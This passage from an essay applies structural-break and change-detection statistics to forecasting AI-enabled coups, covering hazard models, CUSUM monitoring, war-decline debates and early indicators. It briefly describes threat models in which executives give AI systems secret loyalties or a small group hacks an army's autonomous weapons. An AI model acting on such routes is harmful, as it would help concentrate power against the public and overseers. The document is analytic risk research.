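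Davidson expects a "phase shift" when AI and robots can fully replace the people in an army or government. As long as AI only helps those people, a leader still depends on them. The break formula represents this better than a constant hazard of 0.0035, but many combinations of β and λ1 give the same 10 percent. With an old hazard of 0.0007, a break that arrives after ten years on average has to raise the hazard to about 0.005. If the average wait is fifty years, the new hazard has to be about 0.013. In both cases the chance of a coup in the first ten years is about 2 percent, compared with 3.5 percent under a constant hazard.

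The rate β could come from forecasts of when AI will reach the point Davidson describes. Someone who sees an even chance of that within seven years would set β to ln(2)/7, or about 0.1 per year. This assumes the break happens as soon as AI reaches that point. If armies take another decade to adopt the technology, the break will come later.

The forecaster can also estimate λ1 by reasoning about the mechanism, as Davidson did when AXRP's host asked why he had chosen 10 percent. He thought it likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that their chief executives would face few effective checks, and that these executives would use AI to gain some influence for themselves. He was less sure that one of them would go as far as giving AI systems secret loyalties, or that the plan would work. It could fail because an army would use hundreds of AI systems in many kinds of equipment,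 and its own security staff would be looking for foreign sabotage. He reduced this to perhaps two steps with a probability of 40 percent each, which gives 16 percent, roughly in line with his 10 percent. He also wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a head of state could seize power by a separate route. Two independent routes of 10 percent each would give 19 percent.

This reasoning is easier to criticise than a bare number, because a reader can dispute each step. But it gives a total probability, and the formula needs a yearly hazard. If the 16 percent is spread over twenty years after the break, λ1 is 0.009. If safeguards end the danger after five years, λ1 is 0.035 during those years, and the assumption of a permanent break is wrong. An argument from mechanism therefore has to estimate how long the dangerous period lasts.

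### Whether allowing for a break improves accuracy

Economists have many more series with breaks than political scientists do, and they have tested when modeling the breaks improves forecasts. This again depends on how much bias the pre-break data add and how much variance they remove.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) works through a simple case in which half of the data come from before the break. The average of all the data then lies halfway between the old and new means, so its bias is half the gap. To apply this to hazards, suppose a forecaster has 500 country-years from before the break, at a true rate of 0.01, and 500 from after it, at 0.02. Estimating the new rate from all the data gives an expected squared error of about 0.00004, of which 0.000025 is squared bias. Using only the newer half removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier, and the expected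 squared error is still about 0.00004. In this example, dropping the old data brings no meaningful gain, even though the hazard has doubled and the forecaster knows the exact date of the break.

A weighted average does better than either. Giving the new data three quarters of the weight and the old data one quarter reduces the expected squared error to 0.00003. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2011) derives the best weights for sudden and continuous breaks.

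In practice, forecasters also have to estimate a break's size and date, which favours ignoring small breaks. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) develops a test for whether a break is large enough to be worth modelling. In a large set of macroeconomic series, breaks that mattered for forecasting were much rarer than ordinary break tests suggested. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), a post about the same research, describes the breaks worth modelling as very large.

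In a broader comparison on 60 American series from 1959 to 2011, Bauwens and colleagues tested several models with breaks, including versions of the two described above, against simpler models that used either all past data or only a recent window. The result depended on how they scored the forecasts. When they scored by the error of a single best guess, a break model came first in 85 percent of the quarterly series for forecasts one quarter ahead and in 77 percent for forecasts a year ahead. But the average gain over the best simple model was under 2 percent and not statistically significant.

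When the forecasts were scored on the whole probability distribution, the simple models came first in about 80 percent of the quarterly series and in nearly all the monthly ones. This score is more relevant to coup forecasts, which are probabilities. However, the result doesn't justify assuming a constant hazard, because most of the winning models used only a recent window of data. Models that used the full history came first in only 21 to 26 percent of the quarterly series.

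Some methods use all the data and still adapt to a break. *SynForecast* (2026) generated panels of 300 artificial monthly series, with and without a sudden jump in level. AutoETS, which fits the whole history, lost little accuracy if the jump was at least six months old. A neural network given only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older jumps but did badly when a jump fell inside that window.

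Most of these tests concern breaks that have already produced some data. Before an AI break there is no new data to weight, so the forecaster can only choose between the old hazard and a guess at the new one. In the example at the start, these gave forecasts of 1.0 and 7.5 percent. By expected squared error, the higher forecast is better if the true probability is above their midpoint, 4.2 percent. If β is right, that happens whenever the true λ1 is above about 0.01. The forecaster could therefore overstate the new hazard by almost a factor of two and still do better than with a constant hazard. If the hazard never changes, or rises only to 0.005, the constant forecast is better.

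### Averaging the forecasts

A forecaster doesn't have to choose one model. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's forecast by the probability that the model is right. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 50 percent to a constant hazard, 30 percent to the twentyfold rise and 20 percent to a fall of the same proportion, with β at 0.1 for both breaks. The average forecast for the next ten years is

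0.50 × 1.0% + 0.30 × 7.5% + 0.20 × 0.65% = 2.9%.

More than three quarters of this comes from the model with the dangerous break, although the analyst thinks it is probably wrong.

Pesaran and colleagues used the data to weight their models, with 82 percent on the one with six past breaks and 18 percent on the one with seven. The two made nearly the same forecasts, so averaging changed almost nothing. With AI, the forecasts are far apart, and the data can't determine the weights. If the break could not have begun yet, all three models give the same probability to everything that has happened so far, so the likelihood ratios between them are 1 and the weights stay at their priors.

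If one country goes five years without a coup, the probability of the dangerous model falls only from 30.0 to 29.6 percent. The average forecast for the following ten years still rises from 2.9 to 4.0 percent, because under the dangerous model there is now a 38 percent chance that the break has already happened unnoticed, and this outweighs the small drop in that model's probability. A coup within the five years would raise the probability of the dangerous model to 69 percent.

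The forecast of danger rises after five quiet years because the break is assumed to arrive at a steady rate whatever happens in the world. An analyst who could see that armies had not automated anything would know that the break probably had not happened and would not raise the forecast.

### Whether the forecast only returns the prior

The most serious objection is that none of this is forecasting. No country has been in the new state, so the posterior for λ1 is the same as the prior, and λ1 affects the result more than anything else does. With λ0 at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the ten-year forecast can be anything from 0.6 to 64 percent, depending on the λ1 the modeller picks. A modeller who wants 10 percent can get it by choosing 0.028, and the formula then makes that opinion look more precise than it is.

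Research on economic series supports part of this objection. Bauwens and colleagues explain that if the parameters after a break are unrelated to earlier ones, a forecast made just after the break comes entirely from the prior and can be unreasonable without strong prior information. Trying tighter and looser priors in their own models made little difference to single best guesses, but for one of the models a change of prior worsened the score for probability forecasts by 13 percent on average. In that study, past segments supplied at least some information about new ones.

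A constant-hazard forecast also depends on an assumption about the future that past data can't test, because it is the same formula with β set to zero or λ1 set equal to λ0. The assumption may be right, and it leaves the modeller less freedom to choose the answer, but it is still a prior that puts all its probability on the hazard not changing.

The break formula also makes the assumptions visible. Suppose one analyst forecasts 7.5 percent over ten years and another 2.6 percent. If they write down their inputs, they may find that they agree on both hazards but the second expects to wait fifty years for the break instead of ten. Their disagreement is then about the speed of AI adoption, not how dangerous it would be. Davidson's 10 percent alone isn't enough to locate a disagreement this way, since many combinations of inputs could produce it.

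Once the inputs are stated, readers can vary them. A government might decide that it would pay for new safeguards if the ten-year risk were above 5 percent. With the other inputs as before, that requires λ1, the hazard after a break, to be above 0.0125, or about one in eighty a year. The government can discuss whether the hazard would be that high without agreeing on an exact number. If nearly every plausible set of inputs falls on the same side of the threshold, the choice of prior has little effect on the decision. If they fall on both sides, the decision rests on a judgement that the calculation has helped to identify.

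Analysts can also test some of the assumptions before any coup happens. Suppose two analysts agree that the break will come when an army can carry out a large operation with machines under the control of a few people. The first uses a β of 0.1, which implies a 39 percent chance that an army will have this capability within five years. The second uses 0.02, which implies 10 percent. After five years, they can compare their forecasts using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and an outcome coded as 1 or 0. If no army has the capability by then, the first analyst scores 0.15 and the second 0.01, where lower is better. If one does, they score 0.37 and 0.82. One such prediction proves little, but a series of them on related developments would show whose estimates of timing deserve more weight.

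The same can't be done for λ1 until some country has passed the break. A forecaster with an excellent record on the timing of military automation may still be badly wrong about how often it leads to coups. Until then, an honest forecaster would report results for a range of λ1 values and explain where each value came from.

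## How soon event counts could reveal a break

Every coup and every quiet year after a break is evidence about the new hazard. Standard tests on a complete record leave out the final years, where a recent break would be. Sequential detection instead updates a score after each new observation and flags a break when the score crosses a threshold. A low threshold shortens the detection delay, the time between the break and the flag, but causes more false alarms.

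### Three monitoring rules

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954 for quality control. The analyst supplies the old rate λ0, the new rate λ1 to look for, and an alarm threshold b. After a year with y events, the score W becomes

max(0, W + y·ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0)).

The amount added to the score W each year is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that year's count. On average, it is negative before the break and positive after it. Without the floor at zero, decades of ordinary counts would push W so low that it would take years to recover after a real rise. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show that setting the threshold b to ln γ makes the average time to a false alarm at least γ observations. An analyst with yearly counts who accepts an average of one false alarm per century would set b to ln 100, or about 4.6.

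The mathematician Albert Shiryaev's rule needs one more input, the yearly probability ρ that the break arrives. The rule tracks the probability p that the break has already happened. Each year p first rises to p + (1 − p)ρ, because the break may have come since the last count, and Bayes' rule then updates p on the new count. This is the Hamilton filter with a dangerous state that the process can't leave. The analyst declares a break when p reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 90 percent and the inputs are right, the chance of declaring a break before it happens is at most 10 percent.

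The table applies both rules to six years of invented counts of coup attempts worldwide, with λ0 at 5, λ1 at 10 and ρ at 2 percent.

| Year | Attempts | CUSUM score | Shiryaev's probability of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9 | 1.2 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 7 | 1.1 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 11 | 3.7 | 65% |
| 6 | 10 | 5.6 | 93% |

Both rules declare a break in year 6. In year 4 the CUSUM score falls slightly, because seven attempts are a little more probable at the old rate than at the new one. Shiryaev's probability still rises that year, because the extra year adds to the chance that a break has occurred. With ρ at 0.2 percent, the probability would reach only 55 percent in year 6.

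Both rules also require the analyst to name the new rate in advance. A CUSUM set to detect a doubling would usually be slow to catch a rise from 5 to 7 attempts a year, because even at 7 the score falls slightly each year on average. To remedy this, Veeravalli and Banerjee describe either trying every possible new rate and keeping the best-fitting one or averaging over a prior for the new rate.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, take the second approach and allow for any number of breaks. Their inputs are a prior for the rate and a probability H that a change point comes before the next observation. They track the run length, the time since the last change point. For each new count, they calculate its probability under each possible run length, using only the data from that run, and update the run lengths' probabilities accordingly. Each run length then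 either grows by one year, with probability 1 − H, or resets to zero.

The method gives a probability for every possible date of the last change. The analyst has to add a rule for raising an alarm, such as a 90 percent probability that the current run began within the past ten years. When Adams and MacKay tried the method on magnetic measurements taken during the drilling of a well, the run length dropped to zero where the readings jumped. The forecasts then became less certain because the new run contained so little data.

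The first years after a break are less informative when the new rate is unknown. Suppose the current run has lasted 20 years with 100 attempts, H is 2 percent, and the prior for a new rate carries as much weight as one year of data with five attempts. If the next year brings 11 attempts, the probability that a new run has just begun rises from 2 to about 4 percent. An analyst who knew that the new rate would be 10 would put that probability at 22 percent.

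### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how quickly any such rule can detect a change. He compared rules that give a false alarm no more than once every γ observations on average, and judged them by their average delay in the worst case. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that an adversary could cause this delay by watching the data and choosing when the change happens, which is a reasonable worry if the events are coups.

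When γ is large, the shortest possible delay is about

ln γ / D,

and CUSUM achieves it. D is the information per observation, the average amount that one year at the new rate adds to the log likelihood ratio. Such a year has λ1 events on average, so

D = λ1·ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0).

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that the false-alarm limit requires ln γ units of evidence and that each observation supplies D units. The paper is about detecting the moment a language model begins to make things up, and it estimates that each token (a word or part of one) supplies about 3.5 units.

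If worldwide coup attempts double from 5 to 10 a year, D is 10 × 0.693 − 5, or 1.93. With one false alarm per century, the delay in detecting the change is 4.6/1.93, or about 2.4 years. By then there will have been about 24 attempts, compared with about 12 at the old rate.

If the combined rate of breakdown in ten stable democracies rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 a year, D is only 0.1 × 2.303 − 0.09, or 0.14, and the delay is about 33 years. A year of observing these democracies provides a twenty-fifth as much evidence as one token of the language model's output.

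| Change in yearly rate | Information per year | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.09 | 49 years |
| 5 to 7.5 | 0.54 | 8.5 years |
| 5 to 10 | 1.93 | 2.4 years |
| 5 to 2.5 | 0.77 | 6.0 years |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.14 | 33 years |

The delay is inversely proportional to D, so faint changes take a long time to detect, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes. A halving of the event rate takes longer to detect than a doubling, because fewer events follow it. Allowing one false alarm per thousand years instead of one per century makes each delay only 50 percent longer.

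### How rough these delays are

Both delays are first-order approximations, which keep only the term that dominates when false alarms are extremely rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that such estimates can be poor when false alarms are more common.

For worldwide coups, the approximation is about right. A cruder rule would ignore earlier years and declare a break after any single year with at least 11 attempts. It would take 2.4 years on average to detect a break and would give a false alarm every 73 years. Raising the cutoff to 12 attempts lengthens the delay to 3.3 years and the time between false alarms to 183 years. But these figures assume attempts are independent. If yearly counts had twice the Poisson variance, the 12-attempt rule would give a false alarm about every 26 years.

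The wave of coups since 2020 would not have triggered a CUSUM set to detect a doubling of the old rate, taken as Powell and Thyne's average of about 3.5 events a year in the decade to 2010. The seven events listed earlier for 2021 raise the score to 1.4, and the three for 2022 bring it back to zero. An alarm by the end of 2022 would have needed 17 events in those two years, so the list, which is incomplete, would have to be missing seven.

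For the stable democracies, the formula greatly overstates how long detection must take. Each breakdown raises the score by 2.3 and each year lowers it by 0.09, so reaching 4.6 takes at least three breakdowns. At the old rate, three breakdowns would take 300 years on average, so this threshold allows far fewer than one false alarm per century. An analyst who accepts one false alarm per century can declare a break at the first breakdown, since the average wait for a breakdown is 100 years at a rate of 0.01 a year. After a real break, the average delay is then ten years instead of 33, but the alarm comes only after a democracy has fallen.

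In this second case, years without a breakdown are weak evidence that no break has happened. Ten such years have a probability of 90 percent at the old rate and 37 percent at the new one, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of no break. An analyst who started with a 30 percent probability that the break had already happened would still put it at 15 percent after those ten years. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 33 years without a breakdown.

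### Waiting for wars

The dispute over whether war has declined shows how long rare events may take to give a clear answer. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, estimated that the long peace since 1945, which could still be a chance lull, would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a trend. He explains in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that the pattern would by then differ clearly from what a model assuming no change would produce. He adds that a model that accounts for who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

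The 95 wars in his data began 1.91 years apart on average. Their battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. When wars vary this much in size, a few decades without a huge one are weak evidence of change.

The wait is so long because each year of data adds little evidence. If the true rate of large wars fell from one every 6.2 years to one every 12.8, as the averages before and after 1940 suggest, then by a rough calculation each year after the break would add an average of only 0.027 to the log likelihood ratio. The 58 years from 1945 to 2003, when the data end, would then favour a change by about 5 to 1. The ratio would reach 66 to 1 after another 100 years and 190 to 1 after another 140.

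In a 2018 blog post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort analysed the same wars and reached a different conclusion. He took the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the size above which Clauset had found that a power law fits, and searched for the date that best divided them. The best date was February 1965, early in the Vietnam War, rather than 1945, which he had half expected. Very large wars made up a smaller share of the 14 wars after that date than of the 37 before it. Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007 for the difference.

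That p-value overstates the evidence because it assumes Hjort chose the date in advance. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the change, calculated from his averages, is 4.7, which exceeds the threshold of 3.84 for a date fixed beforehand but not the 8.86 for a date found by searching. He also ran two tests that did not specify a date. One did not reject a constant distribution, and the other, tuned to find change points, gave a p-value of 0.06. He acknowledges that the confidence sets for the date are very wide.

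*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) then modelled the sizes of all the wars instead of only the largest. It covered 95 wars from 1816 to 2007 and used a distribution that behaves like a power law for the largest ones. The most likely change point moved to 1950, the year the Korean War began. Hjort told the research magazine Apollon that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference in deaths before and after was clear. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and MacKay, 2020) used a broader set of wars and also found a possible change around 1950, with other candidates in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994.

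Part of the disagreement comes from which wars each side examined. In Hjort's blog post, the median war killed about 11,800 people before 1945 and 5,300 afterwards. A shift among wars of ordinary size is easier to detect than a shift among the largest, because ordinary wars are more common. But it is also less reassuring, since a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. Population growth also matters, since Hjort found a statistically significant decline once he divided each war's deaths by the world's population at the time.

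The two sides also interpret nonsignificant results differently. According to the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, Clauset and Braumoeller each fitted separate power laws to the periods before and after the Second World War. Neither could reject equal slopes, and both took this as a sign of continuity. But with so few large wars since 1945, the test could easily miss a real change. Clauset himself notes that opposing trends in related variables could be hiding such a change.

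Neither side has shown that the other is wrong. Nygård and colleagues' evidence makes it less plausible that the process did not change at all, but Clauset's estimate is still a fair guide to how long it could take to settle the question from the record of large wars alone. Researchers were still arguing about a possible break in 1950 70 years later, and breakdowns of stable democracies are even rarer than wars.

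### Pooling countries and counting failures

Pooling countries with the same hazard speeds up detection because their information adds up. If 50 stable democracies all face the same tenfold rise in hazard, their combined rate goes from 0.05 to 0.5 events a year. This gives five times as much information per year as ten such countries would, and the approximate detection delay falls from 33 years to 6.6.

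If the break affects only ten of the 50 countries, pooling slows detection. The combined rate rises from 0.05 to 0.14, and that rise provides less than two fifths of the information that the ten countries would provide on their own. Once the analyst detects the change, dividing the new rate equally gives each country a hazard of 0.0028. That is less than a third of the true hazard for the ten affected countries and almost three times the true hazard for the other 40.

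The problem is much worse if the pool includes coup-prone countries. Suppose there are five coup attempts a year worldwide, and AI raises the combined rate in ten stable democracies from 0.01 to 0.1 a year. The worldwide total rises only from 5 to 5.09, so it could look normal despite the tenfold increase in those democracies. Watching only the total gives about 1/170 of the information that watching the ten democracies would give.

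Keeping a separate score for each group of countries avoids much of this problem. With five groups, allowing each one false alarm every 500 years gives a total of about one per century. This raises the threshold from 4.6 to 6.2 and lengthens the detection delay by about 35 percent, a minor drawback if only one group is likely to be affected. The analyst must choose the groups before the data arrive, for example by how far their armies have automated, or will be tempted to define them around the latest coups.

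Clauset also considers pooling civil wars with interstate wars. Civil wars are about three times as numerous, so this would quadruple the data. But it would reveal a break sooner only if the two kinds of war had changed together.

Counting failed coup attempts along with successful ones also adds data. If half of all attempts succeed and the rate of attempts doubles, counting every attempt gives twice as much information as counting only successes, which halves the delay in detecting the break. The counts are somewhat less accurate, though, because failed attempts are harder to classify.

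Counting attempts won't reveal a break if AI changes how often they succeed but not how often they happen. Suppose attempts stay at five a year while the success rate rises from 45 to 64 percent, as it did in the version of Baker and colleagues' model where AI did half the participants' work. Detecting the rise would take about 26 years by counting successes and about 13 by scoring each attempt as a success or failure. An analyst should therefore record both attempts and outcomes and monitor them separately.

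### When the first event is irreversible

Every rule described here relies on events for evidence of a break. In the stable-democracies example, the CUSUM score stays at zero until the first breakdown, however dangerous the new state is. Shiryaev's probability can rise during quiet years, but that rise comes from the prior, not the counts. If the first breakdown is a seizure of power that nobody can reverse, that country will have had no warning from the counts.

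Other countries may still get a useful warning from event counts. If one of the ten democracies falls after ten quiet years, an analyst who put the probability of a break at 30 percent at the start would raise it to 64 percent. The other nine could act on that estimate if they still had time and the seizure of power did not extend to them. A single worldwide event would leave no other countries to act on the warning.

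Failed attempts are the only events that could give a country warning before its first successful coup, and AI might make them rarer. At a success rate of 45 percent, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one attempt fails before the first success. If AI did all the participants' work and raised the success rate to 80 percent, as in the same extension of Baker and colleagues' model, that chance would fall to 20 percent. A government that wants earlier warning has to watch for changes that come before any coup attempt, such as a change in how many people control its automated forces.

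## Other evidence that a break has begun

Several indicators could change before any coup happens, but how strongly each one points to a break depends on its likelihood ratio. A sign that accompanies nearly every break is still weak evidence if it is also common without one.

The table applies this to the hypothesis that AI has already raised the hazard of democratic breakdown in some group of countries. The percentages are invented, based on judgement, and a reader who gives the rival explanations more weight would choose different ones. The last column gives the ratio when someone looks for the sign and doesn't find it, so a value below 1 is evidence against a break.

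| Indicator | Main rival explanation | Chance with and without a break | Ratio if seen | Ratio if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal a powerful new AI capability | General progress in AI | 90% and 80% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| A few people control automated security or administrative work on a large scale | Safeguards make such control harmless | 90% and 5% | 18 | 0.11 |
| Coup attempts and foiled plots together double | Better detection, or invented plots | 50% and 20% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
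| Experts' democracy scores fall faster than before | Stricter coding, or older political causes | 60% and 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Forecasting models predict far too few breakdowns | Faulty models, or changes in coding | 60% and 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| The hazard rises first and most where AI use is heaviest | Governments in danger buy more AI | 70% and 15% | 4.7 | 0.35 |

### A new capability

In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model with such strong cyber abilities that the company considered it too dangerous for public release. One writer on AI governance then concluded that some routes to an AI-enabled coup had become more plausible, mainly because a smaller group could now disrupt important digital systems at a decisive moment. An example from Forethought's work is hacking an army's autonomous weapons during a constitutional crisis.

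Anthropic also started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Mythos so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers caught up. The writer welcomed the programme but worried that it left a private company to decide who could defend themselves.

A finding about AI capabilities can raise the forecast risk of a coup without being evidence that the hazard has already changed. Suppose an opportunity for a coup by hacking requires three things within five years: AI with the necessary skill (50 percent likely), an army that depends on autonomous weapons (20 percent), and defenders who fail to secure them (30 percent). If each probability is conditional on the requirements listed before it, the chance of all three is 3 percent. Learning that the skill exists raises it to 6 percent. If defenders respond to the news by repairing their systems and halve their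 chance of failing, the forecast returns to 3 percent.

The size of the update also depends on how surprising the finding is. An analyst who already thought the skill 90 percent likely would raise the forecast by only a ninth. The finding is very weak evidence about whether a break has already begun, because general progress in AI would probably have produced such a model whether or not one had.

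### How many people could refuse

The second indicator in the table is closer to the mechanism that Forethought describes. To measure it, an analyst could pick a large operation, such as occupying a capital or cutting off a province's public payments, and count the people who could stop it by refusing to take part. Procurement contracts, staffing levels and rules for authorising operations would help with the count.

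A small fall in this number can make plotters much more likely to get the cooperation they need. Suppose a plot needs ten people, and each has a one-half chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The plotters would win over all ten about once in 1,000 tries. If automation reduces the number to three, they would succeed one time in eight, or 128 times as often. The actual increase would be smaller, because real plotters approach people they expect to be sympathetic, and people who waver often follow their colleagues.

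If a thorough inspection finds no such concentration of control, that is strong evidence against a break. With the percentages in the table, it would lower a 30 percent probability of a break to 4 percent. In the earlier example of ten stable democracies, ten years without a breakdown lowered the same probability only to 15 percent. But if secrecy led inspectors to miss half of all cases, finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 20 percent.

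The ratio of 18 for finding concentrated control assumes that such control is dangerous. Someone who expects the machines to refuse illegal orders would put the ratio much closer to 1. In the break formula, this indicator is mainly evidence about when the break arrives, and provides little about λ1, the hazard after it.

### Plots that never become attempts

Leaders usually try to stop threats they see coming. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that this prevents many coups and revolutions. A leader who fears a coup may purge disloyal supporters, while one who fears a popular uprising may share power more widely. If these measures work, a record of coups and revolutions will not show that the threat existed.

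They studied this in two steps. First, they estimated the yearly risk of a coup and of a revolution from the leader's health and time in office, the economy, protests and existing institutions. The coup estimates cover 162 countries and 7,432 country-years. Second, they tested whether these risks predicted changes in the size of a leader's "winning coalition", the group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. They measured the coalition's size on a scale from 0 to 1, using V-Dem data about elections, parties and succession.

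A ten-percentage-point increase in the estimated risk of a coup was associated with a contraction of about 0.04 on this scale over three years. The same increase in the risk of a revolution was associated with an expansion of about 0.014. In a more flexible version of the model, actual coups had no consistent effect on the direction of change, but a high risk of a coup still led to contraction in countries with mid-sized coalitions.

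The evidence that leaders were responding to a threat is indirect. The first step explains less than a tenth of the variation in coups, leaving aside fixed differences between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect poor predictions because leaders defuse the threats they can see, but a model that lacks important causes would also predict poorly. A recession could also change institutions without making the leader fear a coup.

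If they are right, the true risk can rise while the number of attempts stays the same. Suppose officers hatch ten plots a year and governments foil half before they become overt attempts. If the number of plots doubles and AI surveillance lets governments foil three quarters, there will still be five attempts a year, but foiled plots will triple from 5 to 15. If surveillance had improved without more plotting, attempts would have fallen to 2.5 and foiled plots would have risen only to 7.5. An analyst therefore needs data on both attempts and foiled plots to distinguish an increase in plotting from better detection.

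Foiled plots are hard to count because governments keep some secret and invent others. Purges are easier to observe, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's results suggest that they can indicate a leader's fear of a coup. But a purge can also be part of an incumbent takeover, so it could mean a higher hazard of either a coup or a takeover.

### Scores from country experts

Expert ratings can show a democracy eroding years before it falls. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025 and 44 that were becoming less democratic, compared with 12 becoming less democratic in 2005 and a record 50 in 2021. These counts of decline include dictatorships that became harsher as well as democracies that weakened, so they don't show how many democracies broke down.

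The fall from 50 to 44 doesn't establish that the decline is easing. An episode can also end because the country has settled into stable autocracy, as happened in Russia and Türkiye. Nord and colleagues warn that the latest count may rise later, as the 2021 count did.

V-Dem's method detects new declines late. It looks for yearly falls of more than 0.01 on its 0-to-1 electoral democracy index, counts an episode once the falls total more than 0.1, and then back-dates the start. A country that lost 0.03 a year from 2025 would not cross the threshold until 2028, so the current count could miss many declines that have already begun.

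In 2025, the United States had the seventh-largest one-year fall since 2000 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which also covers civil liberties and checks on the executive. Five of the six larger falls followed military coups, and the sixth followed a self-coup in Tunisia. Nord and colleagues describe a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. The measure of legislative constraints fell by a third, while the electoral measures remained stable.

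Taken alone, this is weak evidence that such falls have become more common worldwide. Six larger falls in the 25 years before 2025 imply a 21 percent chance of at least one in any given year. If the rate had doubled, the chance would be 38 percent, which is only 1.8 times as high. This fall is stronger evidence of a change in old, rich democracies, where none of the other six happened, though that change need not involve AI.

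### Whether the experts have become stricter

Ratings can also fall because experts become harsher in judging the same behaviour. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked for signs of global decline in indicators that require little judgement. The share of elections that ruling parties lose has been roughly constant since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything, fallen. Leaders tried to evade term limits in 60 of 234 cases between 2000 and 2018, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail has risen since the early 2000s, but the number murdered has declined since about 2008.

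In Little and Meng's model, the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in an error that all coders share. Heavier news coverage of democratic decline could produce such an error. Adding coders would average out their individual mistakes but not the shared error. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for coders who are stricter or more lenient than others, but assumes that each coder's standards stay constant over time.

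The average country's liberal democracy score has fallen by about 0.04 from its 2012 peak of 0.41, so even a shared drift that small in coders' ratings would explain the whole fall. The population-weighted average has dropped by about 0.12 since 2003, which is harder to attribute to drift. Little and Meng point out, however, that weighted trends depend heavily on how coders rate a few very large countries.

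Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested part of this explanation on 334 V-Dem experts. Of these, 88 percent thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about the country they knew best. To see whether pessimism about the world caused pessimism about the country, the researchers asked a random half of the experts about the world first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), this group rated the trend in their own country's democracy at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

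The same treatment did make experts significantly gloomier about trends in their country's restaurants, by 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can separate global impressions from their knowledge of local democracy. But the 95 percent interval for the effect on democracy ran from −0.11 to 0.02, so that effect could be just as large. Changing the order of questions is also a much weaker treatment than ten years of news coverage. The experiment is evidence against a strong effect of global pessimism, but it doesn't rule out a modest drift in standards.

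Leaders may instead have turned to subtler methods that experts notice but simple indicators don't capture. Little and Meng reply that if these methods worked, incumbents should be winning more elections, and they aren't. This is a reasonable test for a decade of data, but elections are too infrequent for it to detect a break that began last year.

As a compromise, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, maps observable indicators onto expert scores. This reduces the influence of any recent change in the experts' standards, but it assumes that the old link between the indicators and the scores still holds, and AI could break that link. If a government used AI to harass opponents in ways the indicators don't capture, the mapped score would be too high.

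### Forecasts that begin to miss

A forecasting model can also serve as an alarm if its errors grow. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a forecast breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than on the data used to fit the model. Their test starts with a loss for each forecast, such as the squared error. Subtracting the average loss in the fitting data gives the "surprise loss". If the model is as reliable as before, surprise losses should average about zero. The test statistic is

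t = √n · (average surprise loss) / σ,

where n is the number of new forecasts and σ reflects how much the losses normally vary. A value above 1.64 indicates a forecast breakdown at the 5 percent level.

A model that always forecasts five coup attempts a year can be tested on the six yearly counts from the monitoring example (4, 6, 9, 7, 11 and 10). In a long earlier record of Poisson counts with a mean of five, its squared error would average 5. For the six new years it averages 13.8, so the average surprise loss is 8.8. The standard deviation of squared errors for such counts is 7.4, which gives a t-statistic of 2.9. That would count as a forecast breakdown, but the test assumes a long series, and six years are too few to rely on the result.

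Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, explains that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. For example, if the rate of attempts and the variance of the counts both fall from five to four, a forecast of five is too high by one on average. Its expected squared error is 4 + 1² = 5, the same as before, so the forecast-breakdown test has no change in error to detect. If the rate stays at five but attempts start to cluster, the variance might double to 10, and the expected squared error would double too.

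Overfitting is another cause of false alarms. A model tuned too closely to its own data will do worse on new data even if the world hasn't changed, and Giacomini and Rossi provide a correction for this. Unlike many tests for structural breaks, their test can still work when the measured causes change, as in a recession, because it doesn't refit the model to the new period. However, ordinary break tests are more likely to detect a single lasting break.

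Bowlsby and colleagues found that political forecasting models have often failed for reasons unrelated to AI. If half of these models would lose accuracy within ten years without an AI-related break, a new failure favours such a break by at most 2 to 1, even if every model would fail after one. A specific error, such as predicting far too few breakdowns, is less common, so it can be stronger evidence of a break.

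### Counting the same evidence twice

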